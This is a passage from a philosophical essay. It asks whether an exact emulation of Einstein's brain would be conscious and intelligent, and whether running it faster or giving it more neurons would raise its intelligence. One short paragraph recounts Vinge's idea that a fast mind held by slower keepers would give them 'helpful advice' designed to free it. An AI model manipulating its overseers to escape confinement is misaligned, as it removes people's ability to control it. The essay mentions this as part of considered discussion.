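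A better reply is that the intuition would also count against brains. Chalmers points out that it seems just as odd that a hundred billion neurons should produce experience, yet they do. David Cole imagined that each of his own neurons was conscious and would find it hard to believe that together they understood English, even though they did.

### Replacing one neuron at a time

Such intuitions lead to a stand-off, and several philosophers have tried to break it by imagining a brain that changes gradually. Zenon Pylyshyn used this idea against Searle in 1980, imagining that chips replace more and more of your brain cells, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaces. You would go on talking exactly as before, but if Searle is right, at some point you would stop meaning anything by your words, and they would just be noises that the circuits caused you to make.

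Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, turned this into an argument about experience. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) He defends the principle that if a system is conscious, any other system with the same fine-grained causal organisation has exactly the same experiences. By causal organisation he means the number of parts, the states each part can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and on inputs. An exact emulation plausibly shares all of this with the brain. He begins by assuming the opposite of what he wants to prove:

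1. Suppose that a silicon copy of him, called Robot, has the same organisation but feels nothing.
2. A surgeon replaces one of his neurons with a chip that does the same job. Tiny converters translate between the chip's digital signals and the chemistry around it.
3. The surgeon replaces the neighbouring neurons too. Chips that are next to each other can communicate digitally, so they no longer need converters between them.
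4. After the last replacement he has become a copy of Robot, and by assumption he feels nothing.
5. Somewhere along the way, his experience must have either vanished all at once or faded.

If consciousness vanished all at once as a brain's neurons were replaced one by one, replacing a single neuron could wipe out a whole field of experience, and putting the neuron back would restore it. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, because no known fundamental law of nature has such a sudden jump.

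If consciousness faded as neurons were replaced, there would be a half-replaced person, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe praises the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains about the noise but hears only a faint rumble. He is still conscious and reasons perfectly well, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes Robot is conscious after all.

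Some people are badly wrong about their own experience. After certain brain injuries, patients who can't see insist that they can. Chalmers answers that these patients' reasoning is damaged and Joe's isn't. This is a fair answer, but everyone we know to be a good judge of their own experience has a brain made entirely of neurons. Someone who thinks that neurons matter for experience can say that Joe is just the sort of person who would reason well and still be wrong about his own experience.

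A second argument concerns the possibility that Robot does have experiences but sees blue where Chalmers sees red. If the surgeon replaces the brain in ten equal steps, at least one step must make a noticeable difference, since red and blue are too far apart for ten unnoticeable ones. The surgeon installs the silicon circuit for that step alongside the original neurons, with a switch between them. Each flip of the switch would make the apple on the desk appear to Chalmers to change colour, but he would never remark on it, because his functional organisation stays the same. Seth notes that a person's experience can change without the person experiencing the change. People do miss surprisingly large changes, but usually while attending to something else, and Chalmers is looking straight at the apple.

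### Would behaviour really stay the same?

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle imagined going blind as doctors gradually replaced his brain with silicon chips. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees. He wants to cry out that he can't see anything, but he hears his own voice say, outside his control, that he sees a red object.

Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could produce this silent panic. The remaining neurons are doing just what they did when they supported thoughts about basketball, and Searle surely doesn't think the chips are producing the new thoughts. Unless the mind can change independently of the brain, a change from enjoying the game to panicking requires a change in the processing. This seems right, and it leaves Searle with the case of Joe, who feels less and less but never realises it.

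Searle also suggested that the patient might become paralysed, which would mean the chips had failed to do what the neurons did. Seth collects reasons to expect such failures. Nitric oxide, which carries signals in the brain, passes through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Some spikes seem to protect the neuron that fires them from a build-up of harmful chemicals, so what a neuron signals depends partly on what it needs to stay alive. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that details like these would make a partly silicon brain behave differently, both internally and outwardly. If it does, we no longer have any reason to expect its experience to stay the same.

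These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could do the surgery. They matter less for the thought experiment about emulation, which already assumes that the copy behaves as the brain does, and for the same reasons. If leaving out nitric oxide changes the behaviour, the program has to model nitric oxide. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle could hold even if every conscious system were made of brain tissue, because the laws of nature might prevent other materials from having the right organisation.

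Block objects, more basically, that the argument begs the question. If experience depends on the material, experience would change as the surgeon changed the material, whatever the patient said. No experiment could settle this, because both sides predict the same report. Chalmers admits that there would be no point in trying the switch on himself, because he already knows he would report a steady red. His argument isn't a proof, and he doesn't claim that it is, but it does make it harder to deny that an emulation is conscious, because anyone who denies it has to accept that someone like Joe could exist.

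### Four logic gates and a computer that copies them

Chalmers extends his argument to something very like an ordinary computer. In his thought experiment, little people replace the neurons one by one, then take over each other's jobs until a single one does everything and keeps written records of each neuron's state. He thinks the experience would survive as long as the causal organisation did. Supporters of integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, disagree.

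Proponents of integrated information theory think that consciousness depends on how much a physical system as a whole affects itself beyond what its parts do separately. For example, if two units can be on or off and each copies the other's last state, cutting the wires between them changes what both do next. This pair has some integrated information. If each unit instead keeps its own state, the pair has none, because no connection between them affects what they do. The wires must also run both ways, so a system in which signals only move forward has no integrated information, however complicated it is.

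On this theory, whether an emulation is conscious depends on the wiring of the computer that runs it, since the simulated neurons aren't physical parts of anything. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch compare this to simulating a massive star, which doesn't bend space around the computer. They suspect that the computer would count as many tiny systems, each with very little integrated information, because each component in a digital circuit is directly connected to only a few others.

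Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, tested this idea on a system small enough to analyse completely. The numbers here come from *Only what exists can cause* (2022). The original system, PQRS, has four logic gates that form a single integrated whole. A simple programmable computer with 117 gates reproduces everything PQRS does, but the computer as a whole has zero integrated information. It divides into small groups of gates, and any structure those groups have is unrelated to that of PQRS. Findlay and colleagues also show that the result doesn't depend on what the simulated system does.

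They conclude that a computer could copy our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without having our experiences. The claim about simulating neurons is uncertain because nobody has done this calculation for a brain or a modern processor. The theory allows for consciousness in silicon. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain whose physical parts affected each other much as neurons do would be conscious in the same sense as we are. The same emulation could therefore be conscious on a chip with a separate circuit for each neuron but not on an ordinary computer, even if it gave the same answers on both.

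This verdict conflicts with the neuron-replacement argument, and *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) uses variations on that argument to criticise the verdict. Suppose a surgeon replaces more and more of a patient's brain with one ordinary computer that simulates the replaced region. The theory implies that the patient's experience would shrink or change without the patient ever noticing, so its supporters have to accept that a case like Joe's is possible.

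In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson objected that Tononi's integrated information theory implies that a plain two-dimensional grid of simple components would be conscious, but a single line of them would not. Tononi accepted this implication. Aaronson admired his consistency but thought people should re-examine their reasons for believing the theory.

Other critics argue that behaviour can't provide those reasons. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) acknowledges that a system without feedback loops could do anything a conscious system with them does, while having zero integrated information. Both systems would say the same things about their experiences. Supporters can test the theory on people instead, for example by comparing waking with deep sleep. But the brain's physical integration and its causal organisation both change when someone falls asleep, so such tests will struggle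 to show which one matters. Whether an emulation would be conscious depends on which one does.

### Seth and the living brain

Seth thinks consciousness may depend on being alive. He defends "biological naturalism", the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. (Searle used the same name for a somewhat different view.) Seth doesn't insist that conscious things be carbon-based, and he allows that people might one day make something both artificial and alive.

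Like Searle, he compares a simulated brain to a simulated rainstorm and argues that simulating a process is only guaranteed to produce the real thing if the process is itself a computation. A computer separates software from hardware by design, but a brain has no such division. Each neuron keeps repairing itself and rebuilding its parts, and its signalling is closely tied to that work.

Seth's positive argument starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its errors, so that what we perceive is its best guess about their causes. Some of these signals come from inside the body. The brain predicts things like blood pressure mainly to keep them within safe limits, and Seth suggests that this is why emotions feel good or bad. This regulation extends down to single cells, which also have to stay within the narrow range of states they can survive in.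 He concludes that experience may be inseparable from staying alive.

Several of the published replies were partly sympathetic. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks relying so heavily on prediction is probably a mistake. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. According to another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, it is very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what conscious systems could be made of.

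Kleiner's objection seems especially relevant to emulation. Seth gives a plausible account of why human feelings are about the state of the body. But an emulated brain connected to a simulated body would also predict that body's blood pressure and act to correct it. To rule out consciousness in the emulation, Seth needs the chemistry of staying alive to matter beyond the regulation it makes possible, and he has much less evidence for that. He says his arguments don't disprove the view that computation is enough for consciousness.

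### The argument in 2026

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, address the objection that a simulated brain is no more conscious than simulated water is wet. They agree that matching a brain's outputs isn't enough, since a lookup table could do that, so they also compare what would happen if someone interfered with each part inside the system. Their central claim is that if consciousness depends on this internal pattern of cause and effect, and a machine physically has the same pattern, then the machine has whatever properties matter for consciousness, even if people call it a simulation. Anyone who denies this has to say what the machine is missing.

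They grant that the missing thing could be chemical, electromagnetic or something else that isn't computational, and their argument doesn't rule such theories out. Tononi and Seth each propose a candidate. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) proposes one closer to Seth's, a physical system that must counteract its own tendency to run down, and agrees with Tononi's theory that an exact brain simulation on digital hardware would have almost no integrated information. It clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, argues that both the biological and the functional camps overestimate their evidence, and that nobody is yet justified in holding an opinion either way.

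### Who would still withhold the word "intelligent"?

Most people who doubt that an emulation would be conscious don't doubt that it could be intelligent. Findlay and colleagues separate the two in the title of their paper. Seth says that because intelligence is broadly about doing, "sufficiently accurate simulations may count as realisations" of it. Block denied that his lookup machine was intelligent because of how it produced its replies, not because it lacked feeling. An agnostic like McClelland could call the emulated Einstein intelligent while waiting for evidence about whether it is conscious.

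Searle thought that nothing without consciousness literally has intelligence, however well it performs. Butlin (2026) notes in *Consciousness and AI* that consciousness is often seen as the mark of true intelligence. But a lot of human thinking is unconscious. The mathematician Henri Poincaré said that one of his best ideas came to him as he stepped onto a bus, while he was talking about something else. It would be odd to say that the thinking behind it wasn't intelligent because he wasn't aware of doing it. Searle could answer that Poincaré was a conscious person who had thought hard about the problem beforehand and recognised the solution when it came. That would mean that an intelligent thinker has to be conscious, though not all of its intelligent thinking does.

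Someone might also refuse to call the emulation intelligent because they think intelligence depends partly on feeling. Seth allows that consciousness may be useful or even necessary for some kinds of intelligence. Perhaps Einstein couldn't have found general relativity without feeling uncomfortable that something was wrong with the old theory. If so, a machine that felt no discomfort would get stuck where he didn't, and it wouldn't be an exact emulation of him. An exact emulation can do whatever Einstein could, so it either has the feelings needed to do the physics or can do it without them.

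## The same brain run faster

A sped-up emulation of Einstein has the same thoughts as one running at normal speed, only sooner. If the slower one is intelligent, so is the faster one. The remaining question is whether the extra speed makes it more intelligent.

### What the speed buys

The basic arithmetic is simple multiplication:

| Speed-up | One second outside | One hour outside | One year outside |
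|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 17 minutes | 42 days | 1,000 years |
| 10,000 times | 2.8 hours | 14 months | 10,000 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 12 days | 114 years | 1,000,000 years |

Bostrom calls such a mind a speed superintelligence, one of three forms he distinguishes. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his illustrations from *Superintelligence*. At 10,000 times the speed of a brain, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. These figures are about right. At the lower speed, three seconds equal more than eight hours of reading, and a four-hour afternoon equals four and a half years. At the higher speed, an eight-hour day equals about 900 years.

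Bostrom also imagines a friend dropping a teacup. An emulation running at 10,000 times human speed watches it fall towards the carpet for several hours, and has time to order a replacement, read a couple of papers and take a nap. Several hours is too long for a one-metre fall, which takes about 0.45 seconds, or 75 minutes at that speed. Three hours would require a fall of nearly six metres. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, tell a similar story at Aaronson's speed, in which the emulation finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails while a coffee mug falls. A one-metre fall would give it about seven and a half minutes. Tomasik (2011) quotes this story in *Sentience and clock speed*.

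Conversation would be just as slow. At a thousand times the speed, a physicist's four-second question would seem to the emulated Einstein to last over an hour. Messages sent over long distances would also seem slow. Light takes about 19 milliseconds to get from London to New York, which would seem like 19 seconds at a thousand times the speed and five hours at a million times, so a very fast mind would work better with colleagues nearby.

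If the emulation is conscious, an hour's wait would probably feel to it like 42 days, because whatever produces a person's sense of how long something has lasted would go through 42 days' worth of steps. Mogensen points out in *Welfare and felt duration* that a minute sometimes feels much longer or shorter than a minute, and that digital people might experience the passage of time very differently from us, but an exact emulation leaves little room for such a difference. The emulation would also sleep about forty times during that hour, since it copies the brain's need for sleep, so a "thousand years of thought" would include a few centuries of sleep.

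### Too slow to have a mind

Dennett (1987) thought speed mattered a great deal. *Fast Thinking* compares two machines that run the same program, one about a million times slower than the other. Only the fast one can guide a body through the world. If it needs a second to notice a car and step out of its way, the slow one needs nearly twelve days. Dennett says that for this reason alone someone might call the fast machine "literally a mind" but refuse to call the slow one a mind.

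He thinks speed matters only relative to the surroundings, and doesn't think anything mysterious happens above a certain speed. A creature that thought a hundred times more slowly than we do would be "worse than moronic" in our world, but it would lose nothing if the events that mattered to it also happened a hundred times more slowly. So the beer-can machine could manage perfectly well in a simulated world that ran as slowly as it did.

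Dennett's larger aim was to explain how biology could matter to intelligence without Searle's special causal powers. He suggested that only brain tissue might be able to run the right program fast enough. He cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, about 100,000 times as many as the best parallel computers of the 1980s. Sejnowski suspected that existing electronic technology couldn't close the gap, but an electronic supercomputer passed $10^{15}$ operations a second in 2008. Dennett also thought it possible, though less likely, that molecules inside each neuron do much of the brain's computing. In that case Sejnowski's estimate could be far too low, and a chip might never keep up with the cell it was modelling.

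Aaronson reasoned that if an emulated Einstein is possible, someone can speed it up a thousandfold. Einstein's brain shows only that a physical system can do what Einstein did at his speed, so the speed-up needs support from facts about hardware. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post that summarises a chapter of Bostrom's book, reports that electronic components can be ten million times faster than neurons and can communicate about two million times faster. But an emulation has to carry out many operations for each neuron at each step, and the detailed model of the mouse cortex mentioned earlier runs about thirty times slower than a real one. A thousandfold speed-up looks physically possible if fairly simple models of neurons are good enough, but much less certain if an emulation has to simulate individual molecules.

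Dennett's argument shows that a mind needs some minimum speed. It gives less reason to think that a mind which already keeps up with its world would become more intelligent by running faster. Extra speed helps when there is a deadline. A chess player with one second per move would, if sped up a thousandfold, have the equivalent of nearly seventeen minutes, and would surely play better. But extra speed would not help in noughts and crosses, which any competent adult can already play perfectly.

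### A mind and its world sped up together

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) examines how speed and intelligence are related. Hutter, Legg's co-author on universal intelligence, imagines a virtual world full of emulated people. If its owners use a faster computer to speed up the people and their surroundings by the same factor, nobody can tell from inside the virtual world. They have the same conversations, and a kettle seems to take just as long to boil. If they can see the real world, they see it slow down, and the people there appear "slower (but not dumber)".

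Davis made much the same point to Aaronson by imagining a film of all human history played at a thousand times the speed and asking, "So what?" One answer is that outsiders would get the results sooner. People who could consult a sped-up civilisation about a disease might have a cure next month instead of in a century, even though nobody in that civilisation was any cleverer than they were.

Speeding up only one side does change how the two interact. Hutter describes the effects from the agent's point of view:

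- If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each thing it observes, but it gets less information for each hour of its own time. Its decisions become better reasoned and less well informed.
- If only the world speeds up, the agent gets more information before each decision but has less time to think about it.

Aaronson's Einstein is in the first position. He can reason about the latest experiment for as long as he likes, but he has to wait 42 days of his own time to receive an hour's worth of news from outside.

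Hutter then asks whether, of two programs that always give the same answers, the faster one is more intelligent. He finds no clear boundary between speed and intelligence. The formal measure he developed with Legg rates the two programs equally, because the agent and the environment take turns and the agent has no time limit. Ann, who scored 0.137 on the two button games, would still score 0.137 at a thousand times the speed. A timed exam would rate the faster Ann as more intelligent, since an hour would give her the equivalent of six weeks to work on it. Both ways of scoring are reasonable, but the exam measures what someone can work out within a time limit rather than what they can work out eventually.

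Pinker mentions that the general factor in IQ scores partly reflects how fast nerves transmit signals. This doesn't imply that a sped-up brain would be more intelligent even without a time limit. In a living brain, faster signals might let a person combine more ideas before the first fades from short-term memory. In the sped-up emulation, ideas also fade a thousand times faster, so Einstein could hold no more in his head than before. An engineer could speed up the signals and leave the fading alone, but the result would no longer be Einstein's brain.

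### A dog's thousand years

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, doubted that speed alone could amount to much. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he asks readers to imagine running a dog's mind very fast: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. He called fast human-level thinking "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more than a higher clock speed, though he found it hard to say what.

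Hutter agrees that humans are more intelligent than dogs and not just faster. One way to see the difference is to record a fast mind and play the recording back slowly. A recording of the sped-up Einstein, played at a thousandth of the speed, would show a man doing physics, and anyone who could have followed Einstein could follow him. The same can't be said of a dog watching a physicist, at any speed. (Slow playback would soon become impractical, though. A single day of the emulation's work would take almost three years to watch.)

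Vinge's sped-up dog is only a partial objection to Aaronson. Speeding up a dog yields no physics because dogs produce none at normal speed, but Einstein produced a great deal, so speeding him up would yield more. The example does make it doubtful that a fast human mind could reach ideas as far beyond people as relativity is beyond dogs, if such ideas exist. It doesn't settle the matter, because people, unlike dogs, can write down a result that took them a month to understand and then use it as a single step in the next proof.

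Vinge thought even weak superhumanity could be dangerous. He imagined a mind locked up by keepers who thought a million times more slowly, and had little doubt that over years of its own time it would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. If the keepers took a minute to consider each request, the prisoner would have almost two years to prepare the next one. But Vinge also expected such a mind to burn out after a few weeks of outside time. This is unsurprising, since three weeks at a million times normal speed are about 57,000 years of the mind's own time. At Aaronson's speed, they are 57 years, about the length of a long career.

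Davis's example of a mediocre scientist of 1910 is harder to answer than the example of the dog, because the scientist does produce physics. He might not still reject atoms after a thousand years of reflection. Some real sceptics changed their minds, including the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who accepted atoms in 1909 because new experiments persuaded him. But a sceptic running a thousand times faster would experience each year's wait for such experiments as a thousand years, which he could spend refining his objections.

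Davis concluded that speed has little to do with what made Einstein exceptional, and he made the same point about Jane Austen. He suggested that running her a thousand times faster in 1813 might have produced *Pride and Prejudice* in a few minutes, though seven hours would be closer, since her first draft took about ten months. But he saw no reason to think that her next novel would have been *Emma*, let alone *Middlemarch*, because a great novel draws on a lifetime of experience. In Hutter's terms, the sped-up Austen would have very little to think about in all her extra time. A simulated Hampshire full of equally fast neighbours would help, but the thought experiment would then require a whole society.

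Aaronson replied by asking what Davis would say if Austen did go on to write a thousand more novels, and a jury of literary scholars who had never read her judged them as good as the originals or better. Davis would probably have to call that output superhuman. But he had been asking why anyone should expect this to happen, and supposing that it does gives him no reason to expect it.

### Ten more bits

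Pinker gave a more technical reason why speed adds little. The number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a search that runs faster by a fixed factor can reach theories that are only slightly more complex. Finding a true theory depends on searching the tiny part of the space of theories where true ones are likely to be, which he says takes quality of intelligence and not just speed.

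To see the size of the effect, suppose that anyone can specify a theory by answering a series of yes-or-no questions, each of which is one bit. There are $2^n$ theories of $n$ bits. A searcher who tries $r$ theories a second for $T$ seconds can get through all the theories of length

$$n = \log_2(rT)$$

If the searcher works a thousand times faster, the length becomes

$$\log_2(1000\,rT) = \log_2(rT) + \log_2 1000 \approx n + 10$$

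So the thousandfold speed-up lets someone consider theories ten bits longer. Someone who had time to consider every 40-bit theory can now consider every 50-bit theory. If the theories were strings of ordinary letters, they could be about two letters longer.

Suppose the true theory takes 100 bits and the searcher tries a billion theories a second. Trying them all would take 40 trillion years. A search a thousand times faster would still take 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe. Pinker described this gain as a "rounding error", and a commenter under Aaronson's post objected, correctly, that the speedup was real.

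Aaronson replied that Pinker had changed the example without saying so. The machine in the thought experiment simulates Einstein, so even before it is sped up, it is as good as he was at finding shortcuts through the space of theories. Suppose Einstein's sense of what was promising left him with a thousand ideas worth trying on the way to general relativity, and he could try a hundred a year. He would need at most ten years, and his emulation less than four days, no matter how many other theories he never considered.

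This is a good reply for the discoveries that Einstein made. Pinker's objection applies again once the emulation has made them, because later discoveries might be much harder to find, even with Einstein's shortcuts. If the first discovery takes a year and each one after that takes twice as long as the one before, a forty-year career is enough for five discoveries, which take 31 years in total. Forty thousand years are enough for fifteen. The emulation would still be an astonishing scientist, but it would have made only three times as many discoveries as the original. If the difficulty didn't grow at all, it would make a thousand times as many. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for physics.

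Problems may get harder as a field matures. For example, a physicist who commented on *Superintelligence 5* described work on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments were fairly simple and won a Nobel Prize. Within a few years, the easiest route to a publishable paper in his area was to sandwich a layer of boron nitride between two sheets of graphene, attach wires at exact positions, and then destroy the surface underneath without damaging anything. He had done one of the easy experiments himself but could never do one that easy again in that area.

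### Waiting for the experiment

Graphene also illustrates Pinker's other objection, that scientific progress depends on experiments, which a fast thinker can't speed up. Particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials produce data only as fast as the physical processes involved allow. He concluded that science would not advance a thousand times faster just because scientists did their thinking at that speed.

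Computer engineers use a formula for this kind of situation, known as Amdahl's law after Gene Amdahl. If thinking takes up a fraction $p$ of a project, and someone makes the thinking $s$ times faster while leaving everything else alone, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Take a project that lasts 100 days, with $s = 1000$:

| Time spent thinking | Thinking after speed-up | Everything else | Overall gain |
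|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72 minutes | 50 days | 2 times |
| 90% | 2 hours 10 minutes | 10 days | 10 times |
| 99% | 2 hours 23 minutes | 1 day | 91 times |

Even an infinitely fast thinker would work only 2, 10 and 100 times faster in these three cases. To get half of the thousandfold speedup, a scientist would have to spend 99.9% of the time thinking. Pinker is therefore right about most of science. A clinical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however quickly someone designed it.

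However, the formula assumes that the project involves the same thinking and experiments as before. A scientist running a thousand times faster would experience a ten-day wait for experiments as 27 years. He would probably use some of that time to reanalyse old data or design one experiment to replace three, which would reduce the laboratory time he needed. Pinker's answer is that scientists know which theories are worth exploring partly from earlier experiments, so without new data even a brilliant scientist would gradually get worse at choosing between them. How far thought can replace experiments must vary a lot between fields. Pure mathematicians usually have no experiments to wait for, so an emulated Ramanujan could come close to the full thousandfold gain.

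Mateus Araújo, another commenter, argued that a fast enough mind could have found special relativity in 1862, 43 years early, because its theoretical basis, Newton's mechanics and the classical theory of electromagnetism, was in place by then. He thought general relativity could have followed the same year, 53 years early, because mathematicians developed the geometry it needs without experiments.

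There is some historical support for his view. Einstein later said that two old observations would have been enough to lead him to special relativity: the apparent shift in the positions of stars as the Earth moves, and Hippolyte Fizeau's 1851 measurement of light in flowing water. The small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that general relativity explains had been published by 1859. But the right clues are easier to pick out in hindsight, and an Einstein of 1862 would have lacked much of the evidence that these were the right ones. Physicists then had little reason to trust James Clerk Maxwell's new equations over Newton's laws, and Heinrich Hertz didn't detect the radio waves that the equations predicted until the late 1880s.

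A sped-up Einstein would also have had to convince other people. One reader asked Aaronson how a machine would know that it had discovered anything. Aaronson replied by asking how Einstein knew, and recalled Einstein's joke that if the measurements of starlight had gone against general relativity, he would have felt sorry for the dear Lord, because the theory was correct. Einstein finished the theory in November 1915, and astronomers tested it during the solar eclipse of May 1919. An emulation of him running a thousand times faster would have been just as confident, but would have experienced those three and a half years as 3,500 years.

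Other people would slow the work down even before there was anything to test. As Davis noted, Einstein developed general relativity partly by talking to colleagues, who wouldn't be running any faster. If he had needed a hundred hours of conversation over the decade, that would add about four days to the emulation's four days of work. Aaronson suggested speeding up the colleagues too.

### A thousand years of Einstein

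If an emulation had started in 1904 and run about a thousand times faster than a human brain, by its nineteenth day it would have had as much time as Einstein had from then until his death in 1955. The remaining 346 days of its first year would have given it nearly 950 more years of its own time.

Einstein's long and unsuccessful search for a unified theory is the obvious reason to doubt that those years would produce much. Aaronson specified that his machine would stay in peak mental condition, which guards against decline with age, but the physicist behind 4gravitons doesn't blame age for Einstein's failure. Except in cases of real dementia, he doubts that older colleagues think much less well than younger ones. He thinks Einstein succeeded because he had the right background for certain problems and was willing to take other people's mathematics seriously as physics. Each success led him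 to the next problem that suited him, until he reached one that interested him greatly and that his approach couldn't solve. An emulation that never aged could get stuck in the same way for centuries. The physicist suspects that, given a thousand years, even the greatest genius would run out of ideas.

This seems plausible, but it rests on very little evidence. Nobody has lived long enough to show what follows a long unproductive period, and Einstein still produced some useful work in his later years. In 1935, ten years into his work on unified theories, he and two colleagues published an argument that quantum mechanics was incomplete. The argument didn't succeed as he had hoped, but it drew attention to entanglement, which physicists now use in quantum computing and cryptography. A few more results like that per century would add up over a millennium. Aaronson accepts that Einstein might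 have produced little more in a thousand years than he did in one lifetime, even with all of modern knowledge, but he calls this "a radical, non-obvious position" and not a sensible default. Nobody has shown whether it is true, and the argument that a faster Einstein must be possible doesn't establish how much he would discover.

The emulation's owners could save its state in 1905 and go back to that copy whenever a later version got stuck. The restored Einstein would remember nothing of the intervening centuries, but he could read the notes his later versions had left on what hadn't worked. He would still have the same background and temperament, so on the physicist's account he might be no better suited to the new problems. But the Einstein of 1905 had just proposed that light comes in separate packets, one of the first steps towards quantum theory. He might accept the finished theory more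 readily than the older Einstein, who spent decades resisting it.

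## A brain with more neurons

An emulated Einstein who has been stuck on a problem for centuries might need a different brain rather than more time. The obvious change is to add neurons. But nobody has ever had a human brain with ten times the usual number of neurons, so an enlarged brain, unlike the emulated Einstein, would not be a copy of a brain whose abilities we already know.

People who make an exact emulation need to know very little about how thinking works. They copy every connection, including the ones nobody understands, and the copy works because the original did. But a scan of Einstein's brain wouldn't show them where to put an extra neuron, which neurons it should connect to, or how it should learn. To make a brain with ten times the normal number of neurons, they would need rules for doing this with about 774 billion new ones.

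### Where the new neurons connect

By the rule in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, a brain with $n$ neurons and an average of $k$ connections each has $nk/2$ synapses. If $k$ stays the same, ten times the neurons means ten times the synapses. But each neuron then connects to a much smaller share of the brain. If the engineers want any two neurons to have the same chance $p$ of connecting as before, $k$ has to grow with the brain. Since $k$ is roughly $pn$, the number of synapses becomes

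$$\frac{nk}{2} = \frac{pn^2}{2}$$

and ten times the neurons means a hundred times the synapses. With 10,000 connections per neuron, which is probably too many, the numbers are:

| | Ordinary brain | Enlarged, same number of connections | Enlarged, same chance of connecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 860 billion | 860 billion |
| Connections per neuron | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
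| Chance that two neurons connect | 1 in 8.6 million | 1 in 86 million | 1 in 8.6 million |
| Synapses | 430 trillion | 4,300 trillion | 43,000 trillion |

Both choices cause problems. In the middle column, a signal may have to pass through more neurons to get from one part of the brain to another. In the last column, each neuron receives ten times as many spikes, which could make it fire almost constantly. The engineers could make every synapse a tenth as strong to keep the average input the same. But if the inputs are independent, their total would then vary only about a third as much from moment to moment (a reduction by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$). A neuron that used to fire only when several spikes happened to arrive together might hardly fire at all.

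One way of adding neurons is certain to keep the brain working, but it doesn't make the brain more intelligent. The engineers replace each neuron with ten identical copies, connect every copy to all the copies of the original's partners, and make each synapse a tenth as strong. If neuron A used to raise neuron B's charge by 5 whenever it fired, ten copies of A now fire together and each raises the charge of every copy of B by 0.5, for the same total of 5. Leaving noise aside, the enlarged brain has exactly the same thoughts as the original, with ten times the neurons and a hundred times the synapses.

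This duplicated brain does show that engineers could enlarge a brain without damaging it. They could then let the copies diverge as the brain learned. Whether it would become more intelligent or just confused depends on its rules for learning, which evolved in brains of ordinary size.

Enlarging an emulated newborn's brain and then raising the child might be better, because much of the brain's wiring forms in childhood. At a thousand times normal speed, twenty years of growing up would take about a week, although the child's teachers and friends would have to run equally fast. The adult would be a new person, and nobody could predict that person's abilities from Einstein's.

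Biologists have already added neurons to the growing brains of mice, with mixed results. In 2021 Lei Xing and colleagues reported that mice given a gene found only in humans grew a larger cortex and had more flexible memories. In 2014 Wei-Qun Fang and colleagues made mice produce too many neurons in the upper layers of the cortex, and those mice showed autism-like features. Both changes were much smaller than a tenfold increase, and the results already depended on which neurons the biologists added and how.

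### Limits that a computer removes

Running a brain on a computer removes the limits that birth and movement put on its size, but only loosens the limit set by energy. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so a biological brain with ten times as many similar neurons would use about 200 watts, roughly twice what a resting adult's whole body uses.

Having more neurons may limit how long a whale can stay underwater. *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* (Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues, 2019) compares the killer whale with Cuvier's beaked whale, which has a similar body size. The killer whale's brain weighed 6.2 kilograms and the beaked whale's weighed 2. The beaked whale can stay underwater for over two hours, more than twelve times as long as the killer whale. Ridgway and colleagues suggest that the oxygen a large brain consumes may be one reason for the difference,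 though they studied only a few animals.

A computer can draw on a power station, but emulating a larger brain still takes more memory and electricity. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the main hardware limits on simulating mammal-sized brains are now memory and the rate at which chips can exchange data, not processing power. Adding neurons makes both problems worse.

Signals also take longer to cross a larger biological brain. If the volume grows tenfold and the shape stays the same, the brain becomes about 2.2 times as long, and signals take about 2.2 times as long to cross it unless the nerve fibres get faster. In an emulation, the delay between two neurons is a number in the program that the engineers can choose. The computer still has to deliver the spikes, so an enlarged brain may run more slowly as seen from outside, but the slowdown would not be noticeable from inside the emulation.

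Running a brain on a computer doesn't remove the limit that experience places on learning. A person who lives for eighty years has up to 170,000 synapses for every second of life, so they probably couldn't learn the right strength for each one separately. A brain with ten times the synapses and the same upbringing might have room for more knowledge, but it would have only a tenth as much experience per synapse.

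### Elephants and whales

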